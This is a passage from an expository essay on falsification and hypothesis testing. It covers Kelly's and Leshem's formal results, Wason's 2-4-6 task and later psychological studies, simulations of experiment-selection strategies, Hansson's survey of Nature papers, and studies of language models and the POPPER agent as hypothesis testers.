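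One remaining difference between the policies concerns the history of a theory. Norton points out that to judge the theory of evolution, someone who believes in inductive support asks how strong the evidence is, while a follower of Popper asks what tests the theory has passed. Norton thinks the first question is the right one, since it should make no difference whether people gathered the evidence through conjectures and refutations or haphazardly. He imagines archaeologists who record everything at a site before builders level it. The charred bones they recorded support a theory about what the inhabitants ate, although no new prediction about the site is possible.

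Norton mistakenly concludes that such a theory fails Popper's criterion. "The inhabitants ate no fish" contradicts a possible report of charred fish bones in a particular pit, so it is falsifiable in Popper's sense even if nobody can dig there again. Norton is right that the bones are evidence whether or not the archaeologists were trying to refute anything. How they collected the bones still matters somewhat, because if they threw away those that did not fit their theory, the rest support it far less.

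The policies also differ after a refutation, when scientists have to decide what to work on next. The evidence always leaves endless theories unrefuted. Reichenbach argued that scientists choose the one that seems most promising, and that this is a judgment of probability. Popper would tell them to choose the theory that is easiest to refute. But that does not rule out the law of falling bodies that changes next Tuesday, which is as precise as the ordinary law. To set it aside before Tuesday, scientists have to count past cases in favor of the ordinary law, and a policy of only refuting theories does not allow that.

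### Methods that are right in the end

In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), the philosopher Kevin Kelly used formal learning theory to study verification and refutation without probabilities. He considered methods that receive observations one at a time and may announce a verdict after each. A hypothesis is *verifiable with certainty* if some method eventually announces a final "yes" when the hypothesis is true and never does when it is false. It is *refutable with certainty* if some method eventually announces a final "no" when the hypothesis is false and never does when it is true.

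These definitions are exactly symmetrical. Swapping the words "yes" and "no" in any method that verifies a hypothesis produces a method that refutes its negation. If observers make no mistakes and eventually see every swan, "There is a black swan" is verifiable with certainty and "All swans are white" is refutable with certainty, because seeing one black swan verifies the first and refutes the second.

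Kelly also considered methods that may revise their answers and never declare one final. For "All swans are white", a method can answer "yes" until a black swan appears and "no" from then on. It eventually gives the right answer in every case and revises its answer at most once. But if all swans are white, someone using the method can never know that its "yes" is final. The same method with the answers swapped works just as well for "There is a black swan".

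The hypothesis that there is a philosopher's stone is still *verifiable in the limit*. An investigator can list all the candidate substances and try the first on one piece of base metal after another, answering "yes" as long as it works. When a candidate fails, the investigator answers "no" once and moves on to the next. If there is a stone, the investigator will eventually reach a candidate that never fails and will answer "yes" from then on. If there is no stone, every candidate eventually fails, so "no" keeps recurring forever. "Every substance has a solvent" is *refutable in the limit* by a similar method, because its negation, "Some substance resists every solvent", has the same form as the hypothesis about the stone.

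In this theory, confirmation and refutation are perfectly symmetrical because every hypothesis has a negation. Popper's asymmetry reflects only which hypotheses interest scientists. They propose laws such as "All swans are white", which can be refuted but not verified, because they want explanations.

A recent result concerns methods that a computer could carry out. Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, considers independent measurements that scatter around an unknown average, and asks which hypotheses about that average a program can settle while making only finitely many errors. He builds on a theorem that the American information theorist Thomas Cover proved in 1973. Cover gave a rule for deciding whether the true average is a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers such as 1/2 or 22/7. The rule works like this:

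1. Put all the fractions in a list.
2. After a large number of measurements, calculate their average and a margin of error around it. The margin shrinks as the measurements accumulate.
3. Find the earliest fraction in the list that lies within the margin.
4. If it comes early enough in the list, answer that the true average is that fraction. Otherwise answer that it is not a fraction. How early is early enough becomes gradually less strict.

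Under one schedule that Leshem allows, after 100,000 measurements the rule considers only the first 10 fractions. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the margin is then about 0.007. Suppose the true average is 1/2. Every fraction earlier in the list eventually falls outside the shrinking margin, while 1/2 stays inside, so with probability 1 the rule settles on 1/2. If the true average is not a fraction, the rule almost always settles on "not a fraction". It may fail for certain numbers that repeatedly lie unusually close to early fractions, but the total length of these numbers on the number line is zero.

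Leshem considers whether the average belongs to a given set of fractions. He proves that a program can settle this with finitely many errors, for every fractional average, exactly when membership of the set is *limit computable*. Membership is limit computable if a program can make a series of guesses about whether any given fraction is in the set, changing its guess only finitely often and ending with the right answer.

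The proof has two directions. If such guesses are available, one can use Cover's rule to find the fraction and then guess whether it is in the set. Conversely, if a program can settle the question from measurements, one can give it the same fraction over and over, as if every measurement were identical, and its successive verdicts are the required guesses.

In an example from the theory of computation, Leshem numbers the fractions and all computer programs, then takes the set of fractions whose matching program eventually stops. No computer can decide in general whether a program will stop, but a computer can answer "no" until the program stops and "yes" afterwards, so its answer is eventually correct. A program can therefore determine, with finitely many errors, whether the average belongs to this set. No program can do this for the set of fractions whose matching program stops on every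 input, because that set is not limit computable.

If a set of fractions is limit computable, so is the set of all other fractions, since one can swap the guesses. Leshem's boundary therefore treats a hypothesis about a fractional average and its negation alike, as Kelly's definitions do. Leshem connects his result with Popper's picture of science as a series of guesses that observations force people to revise. A computable method of revision that eventually stops being wrong exists for every hypothesis inside the boundary and for none outside it.

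Being right in the end is a weak guarantee, however, because it does not restrict a method's output at any particular time. A method could output "Some swans are black" until it had seen a million white ones, then switch to "All swans are white" until a black one appeared, and it would still be right in the end. Nor does any of these methods show when it has made its last error. A doctor choosing a treatment this week, or an engineer choosing between two laws of falling bodies, needs to know how well the present evidence supports each option, which still requires comparing the likelihoods of the evidence on rival hypotheses.

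## Choosing between tests that look for agreement and tests that look for conflict

Popper's advice to look for refutations would be unnecessary if people already did so. Psychologists have studied whether they do by giving people something to explain and watching which tests they choose.

### Wason's number task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, the psychologist Peter Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason said whether the set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, he told them so, and they carried on for up to 45 minutes.

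The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most students guessed a narrower rule, usually "numbers going up by two", and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. Wason said yes, because any set that goes up by two is also in increasing order. A student could continue like this forever without finding out that the real rule was wider.

Six students announced the right rule first, 22 announced a wrong one first, and one never announced any. Wason also compared each student's sets with the reasons the student had written down, and calculated the ratio of sets that conflicted with a reason to sets that agreed with one.

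| First rule announced | Students | Average number of sets tried beforehand | Conflicting sets per agreeing set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 8.0 | 1.79 |
| Wrong | 22 | 3.7 | 0.24 |

One of the six, a woman of 25, first tried even numbers going up by two, then by four. Wason said no to 6, 4, 2 but yes to 8, 54, 98 and to 1, 17, 23, and she announced the right rule after nine minutes. A woman of 19 first announced that the numbers went up by two. She then proposed that the middle number was the average of the other two, and after that, that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two. These last two rules are the same in different words. She gave up after 45 minutes. Wason compared this kind of rewording to magic, in which people can blame a spell's failure on how somebody pronounced it.

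A "no" from Wason did not necessarily count against the wrong rule, "numbers going up by two". That rule also excludes 6, 4, 2, so the "no" to that set agreed with it. Only a "yes" to a set that broke the wrong rule, such as 1, 17, 23, could refute it.

Wason concluded that "very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs" when a problem does not look scientific. In his view, they lacked the willingness Popper had described to refute their own ideas. He suggested that the 13 students who announced just one wrong rule may have been used to number puzzles with a single right answer, and ten of them got the rule right at their next attempt. He thought this could not explain the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules, since they already knew that several rules could fit. These nine may have been using their announcements as tests, because he would tell them whether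 they were right, but scientists have nobody who can tell them that.

### When a "yes" case is the better test

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha agreed that people mostly test cases where their hypothesis predicts a "yes", as Wason's students did with 8, 10, 12. But they thought Wason and his successors had confused this with trying to avoid refutation. Testing such a case can still refute the hypothesis, because the answer may turn out to be "no".

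Suppose a doctor thinks that a disease affects everyone with a certain set of risk factors and nobody else. Of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease and 100 have the risk factors, but only 50 have both.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the risk factors ("yes") | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Lacks the risk factors ("no") | 50 | 850 | 900 |

The hypothesis is false, and the doctor can discover this by finding a healthy person with the risk factors or an ill person without them. If the doctor examines a random person with the risk factors, the probability of a refutation is 50/100, or 0.5. For a random person without them, it is 50/900, or about 0.06. The doctor would have to examine about 12 people without the risk factors to match the chance of a refutation from examining one person with them.

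The hypothesis makes 50 mistakes of each kind, but the mistakes among the "yes" cases are spread over 100 people and those among the "no" cases over 900. This happens whenever the property is rare and the hypothesis predicts roughly the right number of cases. In symbols, let *t* be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose that the hypothesis predicts the same share. Then

chance that a "yes" case refutes = chance that a "no" case refutes × (1 − *t*)/*t*

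Here *t* is 0.1, so a "yes" case is nine times as likely as a "no" case to refute the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha argued that most properties people try to predict are rare in this sense. If 80% of a population had a disease, researchers would probably try to explain who was immune.

The same reasoning applies to someone who starts from known patients. Half of the ill people in the table lack the risk factors, so checking the history of a random patient refutes the hypothesis with probability 0.5. Checking the history of a random healthy person refutes it with probability 50/900. Klayman and Ha gave the example of meteorologists studying tornadoes, who go to areas where they expect tornadoes or where somebody has seen one, and seldom search in calm weather.

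The choice also depends on which mistakes are worse. An employer who worries mainly about hiring incompetent people should check up on the applicants judged competent, which means testing "yes" cases. With a dangerous infectious disease, missing a patient may be worse than treating a healthy person by mistake. Doctors then have reason to test people they expect to be healthy, even though most of those tests will find nothing.

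### Why Wason's task reverses the advice

Wason's students had to find a rule that covered *all and only* the sets he would accept, as the doctor's hypothesis does for the disease. Their hypothesis, "numbers going up by two", was far too narrow. If the numbers run from 1 to 100, there are a million possible sets of three. Of these, 161,700 are in increasing order and so fit Wason's rule, but only 96 go up by two. All 96 also fit his rule, so a "yes" case can never refute the students' hypothesis, while a random "no" case refutes it about 16% of the time.

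The result would be different if Wason had chosen another rule that fits 2, 4, 6. The table gives the chance that one test refutes "numbers going up by two" under three possible rules.

| Real rule | "Yes" case refutes | Random "no" case refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Three numbers in increasing order | 0 | 0.16 |
| Three even numbers in any order | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Three consecutive even numbers, going up | 0.5 | 0 |

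Under the last rule, a student who tested only sets that break "numbers going up by two" would hear only "no", and would become as confident and as wrong as Wason's students. Wason's task shows the danger of relying on "yes" cases, as he intended, but it does not show that the habit is bad in general. People usually don't know which row of the table applies to them, so it makes sense to try both kinds of case.

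The choice is simpler for a law such as "All ravens are black". The law allows other things to be black, so only a "yes" case, here a raven, can refute it.

Klayman and Ha thought that people choose "yes" cases by default, especially when they know little about the problem or have a lot to think about, rather than because they have worked all this out. They also thought that the strategy often works well enough that people never notice its limits.

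### Telling people to look for refutations

If people fail Wason's task because they do not look for refutations, telling them to do so should help. Several researchers have tried this, some with tasks that look more like research. Mynatt and Doherty (1975) used a computer simulation in *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment*, and published a fuller account with Ryan Tweney in 1977. Students fired particles at shapes on a screen, formed a hypothesis about what stopped the particles, and then chose one screen from each of several pairs to continue on. One screen in each pair would probably produce observations that agreed with the student's hypothesis, and the other let the student test alternatives.

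Students mostly chose screens that would probably agree with their hypothesis, and instructions to confirm it, refute it, or simply test it made little difference. But students who came across an observation that clearly contradicted a wrong hypothesis generally gave up the hypothesis, so their difficulty was mainly in finding such observations.

In a second experiment, published in 1978, the three psychologists made the world more complicated. Sixteen students explored it for hours, half of them after training in how to design tests that eliminate hypotheses. The training had little effect. Students often kept a hypothesis after a contrary result, or dropped it and came back to it later, and nobody worked out the laws completely. Keeping a hypothesis is not obviously a mistake in a world this complicated, because the hypothesis may be partly right and dropping it at the first failure would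 lose the part that works. Astronomers would have lost Newton's theory this way if they had dropped it when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit.

Tweney and several colleagues returned to Wason's task in 1980. Students told to look for refutations tried more sets that broke the rule they had guessed, but did not find the right rule more often. A small change of wording worked much better. The experimenters called every set either "DAX" or "MED", instead of saying whether it fit the rule, and asked for the rule behind each label. DAX sets were those in increasing order, and MED sets were all the others. About 60% of the students got the rule right at their first announcement, compared with 21% in Wason's experiment.

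Klayman and Ha note that these students proposed even fewer sets that they expected to break the rule they were testing, so they had not become more willing to refute themselves. They had two rules in mind and tested each with "yes" cases. A student who thinks that DAX means "going up by two" may propose 2, 4, 7 as an example of MED. The experimenter answers "DAX", which shows that the student's idea of DAX is too narrow. A student in Wason's version could have refuted "going up by two" with the same numbers, but would have had to think of them as breaking the rule instead of as an example of something.

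Instructions to refute did help in a 1984 experiment by Michael and Margaret Gorman. They did not tell students whether an announced rule was right, so the students could not use announcements as tests. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) found that undergraduates consistently tried to refute hypotheses when they only had to assess them. When they also had to come up with the hypotheses, as in Wason's task, they used a different strategy.

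### Poletiek's paradox

The Dutch psychologist Fenna Poletiek argued in 1996 that nobody can follow the instruction to refute their own best guess. A test refutes a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is false, so a student who is 80% sure that the rule is "numbers going up by two" must give every test at least an 80% chance of not refuting it. If the student proposes 2, 4, 7, which breaks that rule, they expect Wason to say no, and a "no" would agree with the hypothesis, even though an observer may call the test an attempt at refutation. A student who expected a refutation would have to believe that the hypothesis was probably false, and then it would be odd to offer it as the answer. In Poletiek's experiment, people told to refute their hypothesis proposed more sets of numbers that broke their rule, but they expected the answers to agree with it.

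The argument is sound for a hypothesis someone thinks is more likely true than false. Wason's students were in this position, since he had asked them to wait until they were highly confident before stating a rule. The argument does not hold for a best guess among many. Someone who gives one rule a 20% chance and nine others less than 10% each can expect a good test to refute their best guess. Popper had such cases in mind when he recommended bold theories, whose probability he put close to zero.

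Someone who is confident in a hypothesis can still choose a test with a real chance of refuting it over one with none. If they are 80% confident, the best available test might have a 20% chance of refuting the hypothesis, and the worst might have none. As the previous section showed, a test that could count strongly against a theory can also support it strongly, so a student can choose a good test without hoping that the hypothesis fails. The instruction to try to refute a hypothesis is also easy to follow when somebody else proposed it, which may be why the undergraduates in the 1989 study tried to refute hypotheses they had not invented.

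### A simulation of scientists who experiment at random

The experiments described so far compare people. The cognitive scientist Marina Dubova, with Arseny Moskvichev and the philosopher Kevin Zollman, compared the strategies themselves by programming simulated scientists. They circulated their results in 2022 and published them in a journal in February 2026. Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) describes their model, in which a program creates a "ground truth", similar to all the facts about an unknown species, such as its height, weight and behaviour. The simulated scientists make observations, build theories to explain them, and share both with one another.

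The scientists differ in how they choose the next observation:

- A confirming scientist observes where the theory should do well.
- A falsifying scientist observes where the theory should do badly.
- A scientist running crucial experiments observes where colleagues' theories disagree.
- A scientist looking for novelty observes whatever differs most from earlier observations.
- A random scientist picks any possible observation with equal chance.

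The program scores each theory on how well it fits both the simulated scientist's own data and a representative sample of the ground truth. Scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with the theories closest to the truth. Those who chose experiments to confirm theories, falsify them or settle disagreements did worse, but their theories fitted their own data well, so by that measure they seemed to be succeeding. Dubova called this "an illusion of progress".

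The cause was a narrow set of data. Suppose a theory about how temperature affects plants fails at around 40 degrees. A scientist trying to falsify it makes the next ten observations near 40 degrees, where failure is most likely, and then adjusts the theory to fit. The new theory describes plants near 40 degrees well but may describe plants at other temperatures badly. It still looks good to the scientist, because most of the data now come from near 40 degrees.

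Dubova wrote in a comment on a blog post about the work that she and her colleagues had expected falsification and crucial experiments to perform best. They ran many more simulations to find out what had gone wrong, but found no setting in which the scientists guided by theory did better.

The model's assumptions limit how far this result applies to real science. Its theories are small neural networks that compress and reconstruct the data. A network always gives some answer and adjusts after every failure, so nothing in the model corresponds to rejecting a law. Popper's argument for seeking refutations concerned universal claims, which the simulated scientists don't make. The scoring also weights every part of the ground truth equally, whereas a scientist like Kepler would not have cared about a random sample of facts about the sky.

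In the blog post *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, Jessica (2022) raised a practical difficulty. To pick an experiment at random, a scientist has to know the full range of possible experiments, and deciding what belongs in that range already requires a theory. The programmer gives the simulated scientists this range. She still thought narrow data was a real danger, and suggested that researchers describe the range they have in mind and sample it more fairly.

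One of her readers gave an example from economics. About twenty years earlier, economists had disagreed over whether people in laboratory games behave as the theory of Nash equilibrium predicts, with each player making the best choice given what the others choose. There are endless possible games, and each side had run experiments on the kind that supported its view. Some researchers therefore proposed testing the theory on games chosen at random.

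### A second simulation with psychological theories

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, repeated the comparison with something closer to psychology. Dubova was one of the team. As ground truths they used four established models of how people think:

- sorting objects into categories
- choosing between gambles
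- the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "green" that may be printed in red
- switching between tasks

The simulated scientist fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to ten starting experiments and then ran 50 rounds of ten experiments each. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each strategy and measured how far the final theory's predictions were from the truth across all possible experiments. Lower figures in the table are better.

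| Ground truth | Error with random choice | Error with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects | 0.074 | 0.093 |
| Choosing between gambles | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| Stroop task | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| Switching tasks | 0.047 | 0.057 |

Falsification did worse than random choice in three cases and better in one, where its error was 0.386. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, so a theory that always answered "one half" would have an error of at most 0.25. Taken at face value, then, the theory that falsification found in that case was still very bad, though slightly better than the one found by random choice. Choosing experiments on which two theories disagreed did worse than random choice in all four cases, and looking for novelty did about as well as random choice in all four.

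Musslick and colleagues concluded that random choice is a good rule of thumb when scientists do not know what the truth looks like. They pointed out that their simulated scientist only had to estimate the numbers in a given formula. Their test left out the hardest part of science, which is finding the right kind of theory. Refutation mattered for Kepler in that part, because he could not remove a misfit of eight arcminutes by adjusting the numbers in his old model.

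### Hansson's survey of *Nature*

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looked at what successful scientists publish. In *Falsificationism Falsified* (2006) he classified all 70 papers that the journal *Nature* had published as full articles in 2000. Berezow (2016), in *Falsification*, gives the main counts:

- 49 articles tested no hypothesis. They answered open questions, such as what structure a protein has.
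- 21 articles had a hypothesis.
- In two of these, the hypothesis was easier to refute than to verify.
- In one of those two, the scientists refuted it.

Hansson concluded that only one article in 70 followed the falsificationist recipe. According to *Forget About Falsification* (2006), a blog post by an archaeologist, 24% of the articles began with a hypothesis that the scientists could have tried to refute. In half of these, either result would have been equally conclusive.

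The 49 articles without a hypothesis are strong evidence against the idea that scientists spend their time trying to refute theories. They do not conflict with Popper's logic, because his asymmetry concerns universal statements, and "This protein has this structure" is close to a singular one. The equally conclusive cases also involve claims of this kind. The number of hypotheses that scientists refuted is harder to interpret, because journals favour successes. Psychologists' hypotheses failed much more often in the Registered Reports discussed earlier.

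A survey of published articles also misses the tests that come after publication. One of the *Nature* papers that Hansson cites reported superconductivity at 52 degrees above absolute zero in crystals of carbon molecules. Its lead author, the German physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, turned out to have fabricated data, and the journal retracted the paper in 2003. Other physicists had failed to reproduce his results and had noticed identical graphs in different papers.

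Persson (2016), in *Is Falsification Falsifiable?*, replied that Hansson had read Popper too literally and that the same articles could be read as fully consistent with falsification. Some of them surely can be read that way, since a team that determines a protein's structure checks its answer against the data and could find it wrong. But if every possible article would fit Popper's account under some reading, the account predicts nothing about what scientists publish, and Popper objected to Adler's theory for the same reason. It is more sensible to treat Popper's rules as advice, as he did. Hansson's survey then shows that scientists can publish in a leading journal without following the advice, but not whether they would do better if they followed it.

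### Language models as testers

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models, the programs behind chatbots, on Wason's task. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and each attempted 80 problems with up to 45 tests per problem. With ordinary instructions, their success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Models that proposed more sets in conflict with their own guess succeeded more often, as Wason's students had. The six models that wrote out their reasoning before answering improved from 42% to about 56% on average when told to think in opposites or to look for two rules, as in the DAX and MED experiment. For the other five, looking for two rules lowered the average from 19% to 13%. Conflicting tests don't fully explain success, because Qwen3-32B solved more problems when it reasoned first (41% against 33%) despite proposing far fewer such tests. The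 hidden rules were also generally broad, and by Klayman and Ha's analysis, "yes" cases are least useful when the rule is broad.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER, a system in which one language model designs a series of experiments and another carries them out, usually by analysing existing data. The system converts each experiment's p-value, *p*, into a score of 0.5/√*p* and multiplies the scores together. If the researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive, it stops when the product reaches 20 and declares the hypothesis supported. Multiplying the scores lets the system decide after each experiment whether to continue, without raising that risk. When it tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal called interleukin-2, the first experiment gave a p-value of 1, for a score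 of 0.5. The second gave 0.0088, for a score of about 5.3 and a product of about 2.7. After the fourth, the product was about 31. Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists did about as well as the system on the same kind of task but took about ten times as long.

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the claim that the gene has *no* effect, and treats success as support for the user's hypothesis. This is the pattern Gelman criticised in psychology. The 5% guarantee also requires that every experiment in the series should find nothing if the gene has no effect. The second experiment checked whether ZAP70 and genes related to interleukin-2 are active in the same tissues. They could be, because immune cells use both, even if ZAP70 had no influence on interleukin-2. The system uses another language model to screen out irrelevant experiments, so its protection against this kind of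 mistake depends on that model's judgment.
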